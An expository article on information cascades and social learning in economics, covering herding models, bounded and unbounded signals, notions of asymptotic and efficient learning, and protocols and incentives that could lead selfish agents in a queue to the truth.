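# Can selfish agents who learn from one another in sequence reach the truth, and what incentives would bring them there?

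## The herding model and the question it leaves open

Social learning is the branch of economic theory that studies how people draw conclusions from what other people do. In its standard model, each person in a queue has a little private evidence about which of two options is better, sees what everyone ahead of her chose, and then makes a single choice that matters only to herself. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently introduced models of this kind. In both, perfectly rational people soon stop using their own evidence and copy those ahead of them, and they may all copy the worse option even though together they have ample evidence for the better one.

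*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a medical case. Each patient on a waiting list is offered a donated kidney only if everyone ahead of her has refused it. Using American transplant data, Zhang (2010) found that patients treat earlier refusals as evidence of a bad organ and become more likely to refuse it themselves. Usable kidneys therefore go to waste while many patients are still waiting.

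### States, signals and odds

The state of the world, θ, is either 0 or 1, and both are initially equally likely. Agents 1, 2, 3 and so on act in a fixed order that everyone knows. Agent *n* first receives a private signal, which is noisy evidence about θ that nobody else sees. Signals are independent conditional on the state, so two agents' signals are related only because both depend on θ. She also sees all her predecessors' actions, but not their signals or whether they were right. She then chooses action 0 or 1 and receives a payoff of one if it matches the state and zero if it does not. A selfish agent cares only about this payoff, so she maximises her own chance of being right.

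Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds. Write the odds of state 1 as the probability of state 1 divided by the probability of state 0. Before agent *n* looks at her signal, the history of actions gives her certain odds, and the probability behind those odds is the public belief: anyone who had watched the queue without a signal would hold it too. Her signal then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that signal in state 1 divided by its probability in state 0:

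odds after the signal = public odds × likelihood ratio of the signal

She chooses action 1 if the result is above one and action 0 if it is below. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form used in most of the theory.

To treat a predecessor's action as evidence, an agent must know how that predecessor turned signals into actions. In equilibrium she knows this, because every agent follows a rule that is best for her given the others' rules, and everyone's beliefs follow from those rules by Bayes' rule. Later agents' actions don't affect an agent's payoff, so she has no reason to impress or mislead them. One can therefore work out the equilibrium from the front of the queue, one agent at a time, whereas in most games the reasoning is circular because early players must anticipate late ones.

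### An example with signals that are right two times in three

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as a classroom experiment. An urn holds three balls, either two blue and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. Students come up one by one, draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess about the majority colour. Each draw is a signal that matches the majority colour with probability 2/3, so a blue ball doubles the odds that the majority is blue and a yellow ball halves them. A student who finds the odds even guesses the colour she drew.

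Let blue be state 1. The table follows the odds through the first few histories; those that begin with yellow are mirror images.

| Guesses so far | Public odds of blue | After drawing blue | After drawing yellow | What she announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | her own draw |
| blue | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | her own draw |
| blue, yellow | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | her own draw |
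| blue, blue | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | blue, whatever she drew |

Learning stops in the last row. The third student would announce blue even if she drew a yellow ball, and the fourth student knows this, so he learns nothing from the third announcement. The public odds are still 4 to 1, and he and everyone after him face the same problem and solve it the same way. Economists call this an information cascade, in which agents choose the same action whatever their private signals, so others learn nothing from their actions. In this example the cascade produces a herd, which is an endless run of identical actions.

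Before a cascade begins, one blue guess and one yellow guess cancel, so only the lead of one colour over the other matters. The cascade starts when that lead reaches two. Take the students in pairs. Both members of a pair draw the right colour with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and a correct cascade follows. Both draw the wrong colour with probability 1/9, and a wrong cascade follows. With the remaining probability of 4/9 they disagree, the odds return to even, and the process begins again with the next pair. If *w* is the probability that the queue ends in a wrong cascade, then

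*w* = 1/9 + (4/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 1/5.

By the same reasoning, if each signal is right with probability *p*, the herd is wrong with probability (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The answer of 1/5 also agrees with the frozen odds, since odds of 4 to 1 mean the herd is right with probability 4/5. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2016) cites this figure and compares it with the 1/3 error rate of students who decide alone.

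Watching others raises a late student's chance of being right only from 2/3 to 4/5. If the draws themselves were public, the law of large numbers would make that chance approach 1 as the queue grew. But on average only 3.6 students announce informative guesses before the cascade begins, and later draws add nothing to what the others know, however long the queue. Which herd forms also depends heavily on the chance order of arrival. Two blue draws followed by two yellow ones produce a blue herd, and the same four draws in reverse produce a yellow one.

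The numbers depend somewhat on what indifferent agents do. If they follow their own signals, a rule that Banerjee uses and says keeps herding to a minimum, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is 1/5. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues they toss a coin instead, so a second agent who agrees with the first may have had a contrary signal. Two matching actions are then weaker evidence, though still enough to start a cascade, and the chance of ending in the wrong one rises to 2/7.

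The claim that a cascade lasts forever also depends on an assumption about how agents interpret an unexpected action. An agent inside a cascade could choose the other action, by mistake or out of stubbornness. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that her successors would then believe what they would have believed if she had taken the expected action. Real onlookers might well infer that she had drawn the other colour. One such inference would be enough to break the cascade, because a single yellow draw made public would cut the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next student would again announce her own draw. Cascades are therefore fragile, but they last in the model because nothing disturbs them.

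### What an action is worth to the people behind

In a wrong blue cascade, each student who draws a yellow ball has evidence that could end it. She still announces blue, because announcing yellow would lower her own chance of being right. Her announcement informs later students, but she doesn't share in what they gain from it. Banerjee called this the herd externality and illustrated it with two restaurants.

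A hundred diners choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and each sees the choices made before hers. Before anyone receives a signal, A is the better restaurant with probability 51 per cent. Each diner then gets a signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the diner whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. She would have done so after either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All hundred eat at A. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee concludes that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

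The urn gives a sense of the sums involved. Suppose the first two students have both said blue, and the third announces her own draw regardless, with everyone behind her aware that she is doing so. Her chance of being right falls from 4/5 to 2/3. With probability 3/5 she draws blue, and the public odds climb to 8 to 1. Otherwise they drop to 2 to 1 and the queue goes on learning until the next cascade, which is right with probability 4/5. Students far down the line are then right with probability

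3/5 × 8/9 + 2/5 × 4/5 = 64/75, or about 0.853,

where before it was 0.8. She gives up 0.133 once, and each distant successor gains about 0.053. By the eighth student the accumulated gains already exceed her loss. The trade is a very good one for the queue and a bad one for her, and in the standard model nobody can compensate her for it.

### Why limits on the signals matter

Whether a wrong herd can form depends on whether a single signal can be arbitrarily convincing, not on signals having only two values. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far one of them can move the odds, and unbounded if arbitrarily convincing ones can occur. An example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that the range of the signal itself is irrelevant. Let the signal be a number *s* between 0 and 1. If its density is 1/2 + *s* in one state and 3/2 − *s* in the other, the likelihood ratio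 stays between 1/3 and 3, so the signals are bounded. If the densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, the ratio takes every positive value, so the signals are unbounded.

Suppose that no signal can multiply or divide the odds by more than some number *B*. Once the public odds exceed *B* to 1 in favour of one state, no private signal can bring an agent back to even odds, so she ignores hers. The public beliefs at which this happens form the cascade set. An action is never stronger evidence than the signal behind it, so the last informative action can raise the public odds from at most *B* to at most *B*², and they don't change after that. Every agent, however late she acts, is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + *B*²). In the urn example, *B* is 2 and the bound is 1/5, which equals the probability of a wrong herd.

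Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a cascade eventually begins with probability one if there are finitely many possible signals. With a continuum of bounded signals, the public belief can approach the edge of the cascade set without ever entering it, so every agent keeps some small chance of acting on her signal. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that actions still settle into a herd in this case, and that the herd may be wrong. The argument fails only for unbounded signals, which are covered in their own section below.

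### Three meanings of reaching the truth

The literature uses several standards of success, and results that seem to conflict are often about different ones.

- **Asymptotic learning**: the probability that agent *n* acts correctly tends to one as *n* grows. In the urn it tends to 4/5, so asymptotic learning fails. Engineers call the same notion learning in probability.
- **Almost sure learning**: with probability one, only finitely many agents act wrongly.
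- **Efficient learning**: the expected total number of wrong actions is finite. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, credit this criterion to Rosenberg and Vieille, who proposed it in 2019.

Efficient learning implies almost sure learning, which implies asymptotic learning, but neither converse holds. Suppose agent *n* errs with probability 1/*n*. If the errors are independent, asymptotic learning holds, but infinitely many agents err with probability one because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. Now suppose instead that the first *N* agents err and all later agents are correct, where *N* is a random number that is at least *n* with probability 1/*n*. Agent *n* still errs with probability 1/*n*, but the mistakes always end, so almost sure learning holds. Learning is not efficient, however, because the expected number of mistakes is infinite. Knowing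 each agent's error rate is therefore not enough to tell asymptotic learning from almost sure learning.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that the first two notions coincide for selfish agents who see the whole history. The two differ once agents may follow other rules. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012) proved in *On Learning with Finite Memory* that with bounded signals, no set of decision rules achieves almost sure learning, even if every agent follows its rule exactly, and no matter which part of the history the agents see.

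Their proof is by contradiction. If learning were almost sure, then in state 1 the sequence of actions would always end in an unbroken run of 1s. There are only countably many such sequences, so at least one must occur with positive probability. But because signals are bounded, the probability of any action in one state is within a fixed multiple of its probability in the other. So if departures from that sequence are rare enough in state 1 for the agents to follow it forever with positive probability, they are also rare enough in state 0, where its endless run of 1s is wrong.

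With bounded signals, then, asymptotic learning is the most that agents can achieve, and some rules do achieve it. Efficient learning is hard for selfish agents to achieve even when signals are unbounded and almost sure learning is guaranteed. Brandl and colleagues note that if all signals were public, learning would be efficient with any informative signals, including draws from the urn.

### The open question

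In *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, Cheng, Hann-Caruthers and Tamuz (2018) constructed a simple rule under which agents with bounded signals would learn asymptotically if they all obeyed it. Because selfish agents would not always obey, Cheng et al. end their introduction by asking in what "reasonable economic settings" such agents "naturally coordinate and achieve asymptotic learning in equilibrium", and how one could "incentivize them to do so in other settings".

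Drakopoulos and colleagues had already raised this concern. They too had found rules that lead to asymptotic learning, in their case for agents who see only the last few actions, and had observed that selfish agents would not follow those rules. They called for "designing a game whose equilibria have desirable learning properties" and tried one natural candidate, without success.

Neither formulation specifies which settings count as reasonable, how much the incentives may cost, or what the person who provides them can observe. These gaps matter because a planner who could see every private signal could solve the problem by publishing them. Later work has mostly filled the gaps, but in different ways, and the answer depends on how they are filled.

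The cases below begin with the rules that would work if everyone obeyed them. The next five settings have no planner. They change, in turn, the agents' signals or tastes, how much of the past they see, whether they care about their successors, how often they act, and whether copying the crowd drives up a price. The newest results, in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2026), concern how often agents act. The cases after that add a planner, who may pay agents according to what their successors do, subsidise the contrarian action (the one that the public belief makes less likely to be right), or choose what each agent learns about the past. Laboratory experiments come last because all the earlier results assume that agents reason as the model requires.

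## Rules that would find the truth if everyone obeyed them

Suppose a planner could give every person in the queue an instruction and count on each of them to follow it. Economists and engineers call such a set of instructions a protocol. It tells each agent which action to take, given her signal and the history, whether or not she wants to take it. Several protocols lead to asymptotic learning with bounded signals, and some are simple enough to work through by hand. They also show which agents would be worse off for obeying, and by how much.

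### Two requirements that conflict

Cheng and colleagues start from two facts about every successful protocol. First, the probability that an agent follows her own signal must shrink to zero. If every tenth student in the urn experiment announced her own draw forever, each would be wrong with probability 1/3, so the error rate would never settle at zero. The same happens if infinitely many agents follow their own signals with some fixed probability, however small. Second, signals must, with probability one, keep influencing actions forever. If they stopped after some point, even an outsider who watched the whole queue would have only finitely many bounded signals to go on and could not become certain of the state. Neither could the agents, who each have at most one signal more than the outsider.

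So infinitely many agents must use their signals, yet the chance that agent *n* does so must shrink to zero. A randomised rule meets both requirements. Agent *n* reveals her signal, meaning that her action equals it, with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise she takes whichever action is more likely to be right. The chance that nobody between agent *n* + 1 and agent *N* reveals is

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = *n*/*N*,

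which goes to zero as *N* grows, so another revealing agent always turns up. This is a case of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If independent events have probabilities with an infinite sum, then infinitely many of them occur with probability one, and if the sum is finite, only finitely many occur. A revealing probability of 1/*n*² would therefore be too small. Under that rule, the chance that nobody after agent 100 ever reveals is 100/101.

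### How fast the errors can fall

Peres and colleagues asked which revealing probabilities work best. In their model, later agents know the probabilities but not who actually revealed, which makes learning harder. A revealing student whose draw matches the crowd's choice looks like everyone else, so later agents learn mainly from dissenters. In the urn example, a revealing student dissents with probability 2/3 if the crowd is wrong and 1/3 if it is right, so agents can judge a cascade by how often someone breaks from it.

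If the student at time *t* reveals their draw with probability *C*/*t*, the number of dissenters by then is roughly Poisson, with mean (2/3)*C* ln *t* in a wrong cascade and (1/3)*C* ln *t* in a right one. A larger *C* makes the two cases easier to tell apart, and if *C* is too small, wrong cascades survive so often that the error falls more slowly than 1/*t*. But a larger *C* also adds mistakes, because the student at time *t* reveals a wrong draw with probability *C*/(3*t*).

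Peres and colleagues proved that the best error rate is κ/*t*, and they found the constant. For an urn with *a* balls of the majority colour and *b* of the other,

κ = 1 / (1 + *r*(ln *r* − 1)), where *r* = (*a*/*b* − 1) / ln(*a*/*b*),

and a revealing probability just above κ(*a* + *b*)/(*bt*) comes as close to this rate as one likes. With two balls against one, *r* is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, which gives κ ≈ 11.6. The error is then about 11.6/*t* and the revealing probability about 35/*t*. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the first 35 or so students all announce their own draws. After that revealing becomes rare, and only about 390 of the first million students do it.

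The speed of learning depends heavily on the constant. A revealing probability of 1/*t* also leads to asymptotic learning, but the bounds in the proof imply that the error then falls roughly like *t* to the power −1/35. At that rate, halving the error would take a queue about thirty billion times longer.

### Letting revealed signals pick the next revealing agent

The randomised rule requires each agent to toss a coin. Cheng and colleagues removed the coins by using the signals themselves as the source of chance. Their protocol divides the queue into blocks that double in size: agent 1, agents 2 and 3, agents 4 to 7, agents 8 to 15, and so on. One agent in each block reveals her signal. Agent 1 is the first. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the signals revealed in the earlier blocks, the revealing agent in block *k* is number

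*t*ₖ = 2^(*k* − 1) + *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + … + 2^(*k* − 2) *a*ₖ₋₁.

The term 2^(*k* − 1) is the number of the first agent in the block. The revealed signals, read as a binary number, give the number of places to count forward from that agent. Suppose the first three revealed signals are 1, 0 and 1.

| Block | Agents | Signals revealed earlier | Revealing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
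| 2 | 2–3 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 4–7 | 1, 0 | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| 4 | 8–15 | 1, 0, 1 | 8 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 13 |

If agent 5 had drawn a 0, agent 9 would have been the one to reveal in the fourth block. Nobody can predict at the outset which agent will reveal, but everyone who has seen the history can work it out. Later agents therefore know which actions were signals, an advantage the students in the model of Peres and colleagues lack.

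Each of the other agents in block *k* averages her own signal with the *k* − 1 signals revealed in earlier blocks. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the probabilities of drawing a 1 in state 0 and in state 1. An agent chooses action 1 if her average is above the midpoint of *q*₀ and *q*₁, and action 0 otherwise. In the urn example this is a majority vote with ties going to 0, so agent 14 would count the revealed signals 1, 0, 1 and her own draw.

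For any ε > 0 small enough that *q*₀ and *q*₁ both lie between ε and 1 − ε and differ by more than 2ε, agent *n* is wrong with probability at most 2*n*^(−ε²). The proof adds the probabilities of two ways of going wrong.

Agent *n* may have to reveal a misleading signal. She is chosen to reveal only if each of the *k* − 1 earlier revealed signals equals a particular binary digit. Each matches with probability at most 1 − ε, so she is chosen with probability at most (1 − ε)^(*k* − 1). Because *k* grows like log₂ *n*, this bound falls like a power of *n*, and Cheng and colleagues bound the probability by *n*^(−ε).

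She may also draw the wrong conclusion when she is not the revealing agent. She has *k* independent signals, and she can be wrong only if their average differs from its expected value by at least ε. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−2*k*ε²), which is at most *n*^(−ε²).

The bound proves that learning occurs but is too loose to show how fast. In the urn example, ε must be below 1/6, so the bound is no better than 2*n*^(−1/36), which stays above one until *n* passes 69 billion. The protocol's actual error rate is much lower. The millionth student is in block 20 and almost certainly takes a majority vote among 20 draws, which is wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time. In a selfish queue, she would be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

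Even so, 6.5 per cent is a poor result after a million students, because only 20 of them have revealed anything. In the conference version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues add an improved protocol in which *k* agents reveal in block *k*, so 210 of the first million reveal. The choice of the next group now depends on whether the number of 1s revealed in each earlier block was odd or even. With several draws, odd and even are almost equally likely even if each draw favours 1 or 0, so no agent is much more likely than her neighbours to have to reveal. The error falls at least as fast as a multiple of log(*n*)/*n*. That is within a logarithmic factor of the 1/*t* found by Peres and colleagues, although their rate is optimal only among rules under which agents reveal independently of one another.

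### Protocols for agents who see less of the past

These protocols assume that everyone sees the full history and can decode it. In *Sequential Naive Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021) found a protocol that needs only a tally of past actions. Each agent takes the share of 1s in the tally as her prior probability of state 1 and updates it on her own signal by Bayes' rule. She then chooses action 1 with that updated probability, which psychologists call probability matching. The tally has to start with one action of each kind, because a prior of zero or one could never change.

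The urn shows why this works. Let blue be the true colour and *x* the share of blue guesses so far. A student who draws blue announces blue with probability 2*x*/(1 + *x*), and one who draws yellow does so with probability *x*/(2 − *x*). Weighting these by 2/3 and 1/3, the chance that the next guess is blue exceeds *x* by

*x*(1 − *x*)² / ((1 + *x*)(2 − *x*)),

which is positive whenever *x* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Blue guesses therefore arrive faster than their current share, and the share climbs to one. Arieli and colleagues proved that the rule leads to asymptotic learning for every informative signal structure, bounded or not, and that with this way of forming priors only probability matching does so. Agents don't even need to know how accurate other people's signals are, as long as that accuracy doesn't fade along the queue.

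The drawback is that the students learn slowly, because the excess shrinks in proportion to (1 − *x*)² as *x* nears one. By a rough calculation, the share of wrong guesses falls only like 2/ln *t*, so more than one student in ten would still be wrong after a million turns.

Drakopoulos and colleagues proved that when signals are bounded and a planner can design the rules, agents who see the last two actions can achieve asymptotic learning, but agents who see only the last one cannot. *Observational Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, 2011) gives the example of a shopper who reads only the latest few reviews of a product. The same model describes one person who receives a new signal every day but remembers only her last few decisions.

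The negative result depends on how the queue switches between actions. Learning requires switches to continue forever, since otherwise the queue could get stuck on the wrong action, but each switch must become unlikely. As in the proof about almost sure learning, the chance of any given switch in one state is within a fixed multiple of its chance in the other. The argument divides the queue into stretches so that the chances of switching from 0 to 1 add up to about the same small total in each. If switches from 1 back to 0 are common in a stretch, then in state 1 the queue may well drop to 0 and stay there until the stretch ends. If they are rare, then in state 0 the queue may well rise to 1 and stay there. Either way, the chance of ending the stretch on the wrong action stays above a fixed level.

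Two visible actions can form four patterns, and the protocol uses all of them. The patterns 00 and 11 record the current verdict, while 01 and 10 appear only while it is being tested. If the verdict is 00 at the start of the *m*-th testing block and the first agent's signal is 1, she begins a test with probability 1/*m* by choosing 1. The next agent chooses 0 whatever her signal, the one after her follows her own signal, and later agents keep alternating between these two rules. If any agent who follows her signal draws a 0, the test ends and the verdict returns to 00. If all of them draw 1, the verdict becomes 11. In another set of blocks, agents test 11 in the same way.

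The tests must be short enough to correct wrong verdicts but long enough that they rarely overturn right ones. Drakopoulos and colleagues let the number of signals that must agree grow like the logarithm of the logarithm of *m*. In the urn, a test in block *m* then corrects a wrong verdict with a probability of about 1/(*m*(ln *m*)^0.585) and overturns a right one with a probability of about 1/(*m*(ln *m*)^1.585). Summed over all blocks, the first probability is infinite and the second is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli reasoning a wrong verdict is always corrected eventually, and right verdicts are overturned only finitely often. The tests never stop, so some agents continue to choose wrongly, but ever more rarely. The improvement is very slow, since even in the millionth block a test requires only four agreeing draws. Drakopoulos and colleagues call the scheme "only of theoretical interest".

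None of these protocols achieves almost sure learning, which Drakopoulos and colleagues showed is impossible with bounded signals under any rule. In the doubling-block protocol, mistakes keep occurring because there are infinitely many blocks, and each has a revealing agent who is wrong with a fixed positive probability. In the urn, the revealing agents alone make about log₂(*n*)/3 mistakes among the first *n* students.

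### What obedience costs

Cheng and colleagues illustrate their model with a coin that lands on one side 60 per cent of the time, though nobody knows which side. Each agent sees one toss, so her signal is right with probability 0.6. The first agent loses nothing by revealing her signal, because she has no other information. Now suppose that the history has made state 1 almost certain. An agent who copies the crowd is right with probability close to 1, and one who reveals her signal is right with probability 0.6, so revealing lowers an agent's expected payoff by about 0.4. The loss rises towards 0.4 as the history becomes more reliable, so the incentive to disobey the protocol grows as the protocol succeeds.

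The average of 0.4 combines two cases. If the revealing agent's signal agrees with the crowd, she loses nothing by obeying. If it disagrees, which happens about 40 per cent of the time, she must choose an action she believes is almost certainly wrong, and she gives up nearly her whole payoff. Obeying changes what her successors see only in this second case. If she copies the crowd instead, nobody can detect it, because nobody else saw her signal. Successors who trusted the protocol would count her action as fresh evidence. If every revealing agent did the same, successors would mistake a string of copies for independent signals.

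The sacrifice is tiny for the queue as a whole. The doubling-block protocol has only about log₂(*n*) revealing agents among the first *n*, or 20 in a million, and together they lose at most about eight correct choices. With these 60 per cent signals, a selfish herd is wrong with probability 0.31, while agents near the millionth place under the protocol are wrong with probability about 0.19. Nearly half of the million are in the last block, and they alone gain more than 50,000 correct choices. People who didn't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to such a rule, like the diners in Banerjee's example, but each of the 20 would know her role before she acted.

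Probability matching spreads the loss across all agents. An agent who is 99 per cent sure of the state loses just under 0.01 on average by occasionally choosing the other action, but a selfish agent has no reason to accept even a small loss.

The same conflict arises when signals are unbounded. Brandl and colleagues consider signals with regular tails, meaning that the chance of a signal that leaves little doubt shrinks as a power of that doubt. If such signals are too rare, selfish agents do not learn efficiently. A planner who could dictate behaviour would make learning efficient by having agents go against the crowd on somewhat weaker evidence than they would choose to. Brandl and colleagues conclude that the agents' incentives are the remaining obstacle, since neither the information in the signals nor having only two actions prevents efficient learning here.

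Concern for others doesn't always supply the missing incentive. Drakopoulos and colleagues found that learning still fails in equilibrium when agents see a fixed number of recent actions and give discounted weight to their successors' success. Hiding the history from an agent would remove the conflict for her, because someone who sees only her own signal follows it willingly.

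## Selfish agents with strong signals or varied tastes

Cheng and colleagues studied agents with bounded signals. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that if signals can be arbitrarily convincing, selfish agents in the standard queue almost surely learn the truth, so their mistakes eventually stop. This requires no planner and no concern for later agents. Agents still ignore what their actions teach others, but this now delays learning instead of causing a permanent mistake.

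### Why a wrong herd cannot last

The proof tracks the public belief, which is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next action equals its current value. An observer who expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one, so the public belief must converge to some value.

Suppose the public belief settled at odds of 50 to 1. With unbounded signals, an agent facing those odds still goes against the crowd with some positive probability, and she is more likely to do so if the crowd is wrong. Every action would therefore add evidence of roughly constant strength, and an endless supply of it would drive the belief to certainty. So the belief cannot settle at 50 to 1 or at any other finite odds. It also cannot settle on certainty of the wrong state, because when the public belief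 in one state is 99.9 per cent, the other state is true only one time in a thousand, and that share falls to zero as the belief approaches one.

The agents eventually settle on one action too. Someone who sees agent *n*'s action but not her signal would do best to copy her, because she knew everything the onlooker knows and also had her signal. So whenever an agent breaks with the crowd, the public belief moves to her side of even odds, or at least to even odds. If agents kept switching forever, the belief would keep returning to even odds or crossing them, and could not converge to 0 or 1. As Bikhchandani and colleagues remark, Smith and Sørensen's result is a little surprising, because every member of the final herd had a positive chance of leaving it.

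### A case that can be solved exactly

In the earlier example of an unbounded signal, the signal is a number *s* with density 2*s* in state 1 and 2 − 2*s* in state 0. An agent who knows only her signal believes that state 1 has probability *s*. Averaged over the two states, *s* is uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose everyone so far has chosen 1, and let *x* be the public probability that they are wrong. The next agent breaks away only if *s* is below *x*. She therefore conforms with probability 1 − *x*² in state 1 and (1 − *x*)² in state 0, and if she does, the public odds become

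(1 − *x*)/*x* × (1 − *x*²)/(1 − *x*)² = (1 + *x*)/*x*.

Each conforming agent raises the odds from 1/*x* − 1 to 1/*x* + 1, an increase of 2. The odds run 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaching 201 to 1 after a hundred identical choices. If the next agent dissents, the odds become slightly more than 2 to 1 in the other direction.

If the true state is 0 and the first *k* − 1 agents have all been wrong, the *k*-th agent conforms with probability (1 − 1/(2*k*))². The chance that the first *n* agents are all wrong is the product of these probabilities, which is 1/4 for one agent and 9/64 for two. The *Supplement to “On the Efficiency of Social Learning”* (Rosenberg and Vieille, 2019) shows that this chance approaches 1/(π*n*) as *n* grows. The expected length of an opening run of mistakes is the sum of these chances over *n*, which diverges. The expected number of mistakes is therefore infinite, although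 the actual number is finite with probability one.

The divergence is extremely slow. Among the first million agents, the opening run contributes about 4.5 mistakes on average, whereas a million selfish agents drawing from the urn in sequence would make about 200,000.

### How common the strong signals must be

Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the exact condition for efficient learning. Call the probability that an agent would give state 1 on her signal alone her private belief, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance that it is at most *x*, averaged over the two states. If the signals treat the states symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when

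∫₀¹ 1/*F*(*x*) d*x* is finite.

A rough calculation explains the formula. During a wrong run on action 1, each conforming agent lowers the public doubt *x* by about 2*xF*(*x*), so it takes about 1/(2*xF*(*x*)) agents per unit fall in doubt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a wrong run lasts until the doubt has fallen to *x* is roughly proportional to *x*. The product of these two quantities is roughly proportional to 1/*F*(*x*), and adding it up over all levels of doubt gives the integral of 1/*F*, up to a constant.

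Whether the integral is finite depends only on how *F* behaves near zero. If *F*(*x*) shrinks like *x* to the power α, then α is the tail exponent, and a larger exponent means that very strong signals are rarer. The integral is finite if α is below one and infinite otherwise. Brandl and colleagues use this threshold throughout their work on interventions and illustrate it with private beliefs that follow symmetric beta distributions, which include the uniform distribution.

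| Tail exponent of the beta distribution | Chance of a private belief below 1% | Chance that the first *n* agents are all wrong falls like | Expected opening run of mistakes among *n* agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.4% | 1/*n*² | stays bounded |
| 1 (uniform) | 1% | 1/*n* | grows like ln *n* |
| 2 | 0.03% | 1/√*n* | grows like √*n* |

The uniform case is exactly at the threshold, which is why its total number of mistakes grows so slowly. With an exponent of 2, the opening run alone produces a few hundred mistakes in the first million. Rosenberg and Vieille also found that the condition for efficiency is the same if each agent sees only the previous agent's action.

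Normally distributed signals, the usual choice in applied work, fail the condition badly. Suppose the signal has mean +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Such signals are often quite informative. A private belief below 1 per cent turns up about one time in twenty, five times as often as in the uniform case. But a private belief below one in a million turns up only about once in a billion draws, compared with once in a million in the uniform case.

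*The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) shows how much more slowly agents learn when they see only one another's actions. If they could see one another's signals, the logarithm of the public odds would grow in proportion to the number of agents *t*. When they see only actions and signals are normal with standard deviation σ, it grows like (2√2/σ)√(ln *t*). For σ = 1, it reaches about 10.5 after a million agents, a level that half a dozen visible signals would reach on average. The next 999 million agents add little more than one more visible signal would.

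The expected time until the last mistake is infinite for normal signals. Sørensen had conjectured that it always is, but Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved this with signals whose log-likelihood ratios have thick, polynomial tails. In their proof, they count runs of identical actions. For any signal distribution, a large number of switches between actions is exponentially unlikely, so a late final mistake requires at least one very long run. Such runs can occur with normal signals, but with thick tails an agent soon breaks them. For every distribution, however, learning from actions is slower than learning from signals. The log-odds always grow less than proportionally to *t*, though their growth can be arbitrarily close to proportional.

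Signals can also be strong in only one direction. Suppose investors must judge whether a market is calm or turbulent, and each sees one price change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero in both states but a larger variance in the turbulent one. A huge change is overwhelming evidence of turbulence, but even the smallest change is only limited evidence of calm. Calculations in Rosenberg and Vieille's supplement imply that a crowd that wrongly assumes calm will correct itself after a finite expected number of mistakes if the turbulent variance is more than twice the calm one. A crowd that wrongly assumes turbulence may never correct itself.

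### Actions that reveal more of the signal

With only two actions, a wide range of beliefs leads to the same choice. Suppose instead that each student in the urn experiment announces a probability that the majority is blue, and loses the square of the difference between that probability and the truth (1 if blue, 0 if yellow). She does best by announcing the probability she believes. After two blue draws, the third student announces 8/9 if she draws blue and 2/3 if she draws yellow, so the fourth can tell what she drew. No student has to act against her own interest, and the class learns as fast as if all the draws were public, even though the signals are as weak as before.

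The important condition is that any change in belief changes the action. Bikhchandani and colleagues report Lee's 1993 theorem that wrong cascades always arise when the available actions are discrete, and they can arise even when the actions form several separate intervals. Even a continuum of actions does not always prevent them. In Banerjee's original model, agents choose any number between 0 and 1, but only the exact right number earns a reward. An agent has no reason to adjust a predecessor's choice slightly towards her own evidence, so she copies it outright.

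Adding a few options can make the eventual choice less accurate. Suppose signals are right 70 per cent of the time and agents face the squared loss, but can announce only 0 or 1. The first agent follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she may also announce 1/2, she does so whatever her signal, because her expected loss is then only 0.25, and a cascade begins with her. The root-mean-square error of the eventual choice rises from about 0.39 to 0.5. With five evenly spaced options, the error falls below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, 49 evenly spaced options do no better than three.

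Continuous actions may also be hard to observe precisely in practice. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues discuss work by Vives in which agents choose from a continuum but see only a noisy measure of what others did, and learning again becomes very slow.

### When people want different things

Variation in tastes can keep actions informative even with two options and bounded signals. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) let each agent's payoff depend on her action, the state and a private preference. Under weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the state as the queue grows, because at any public belief some agents' tastes leave them nearly indifferent, and those agents follow their signals.

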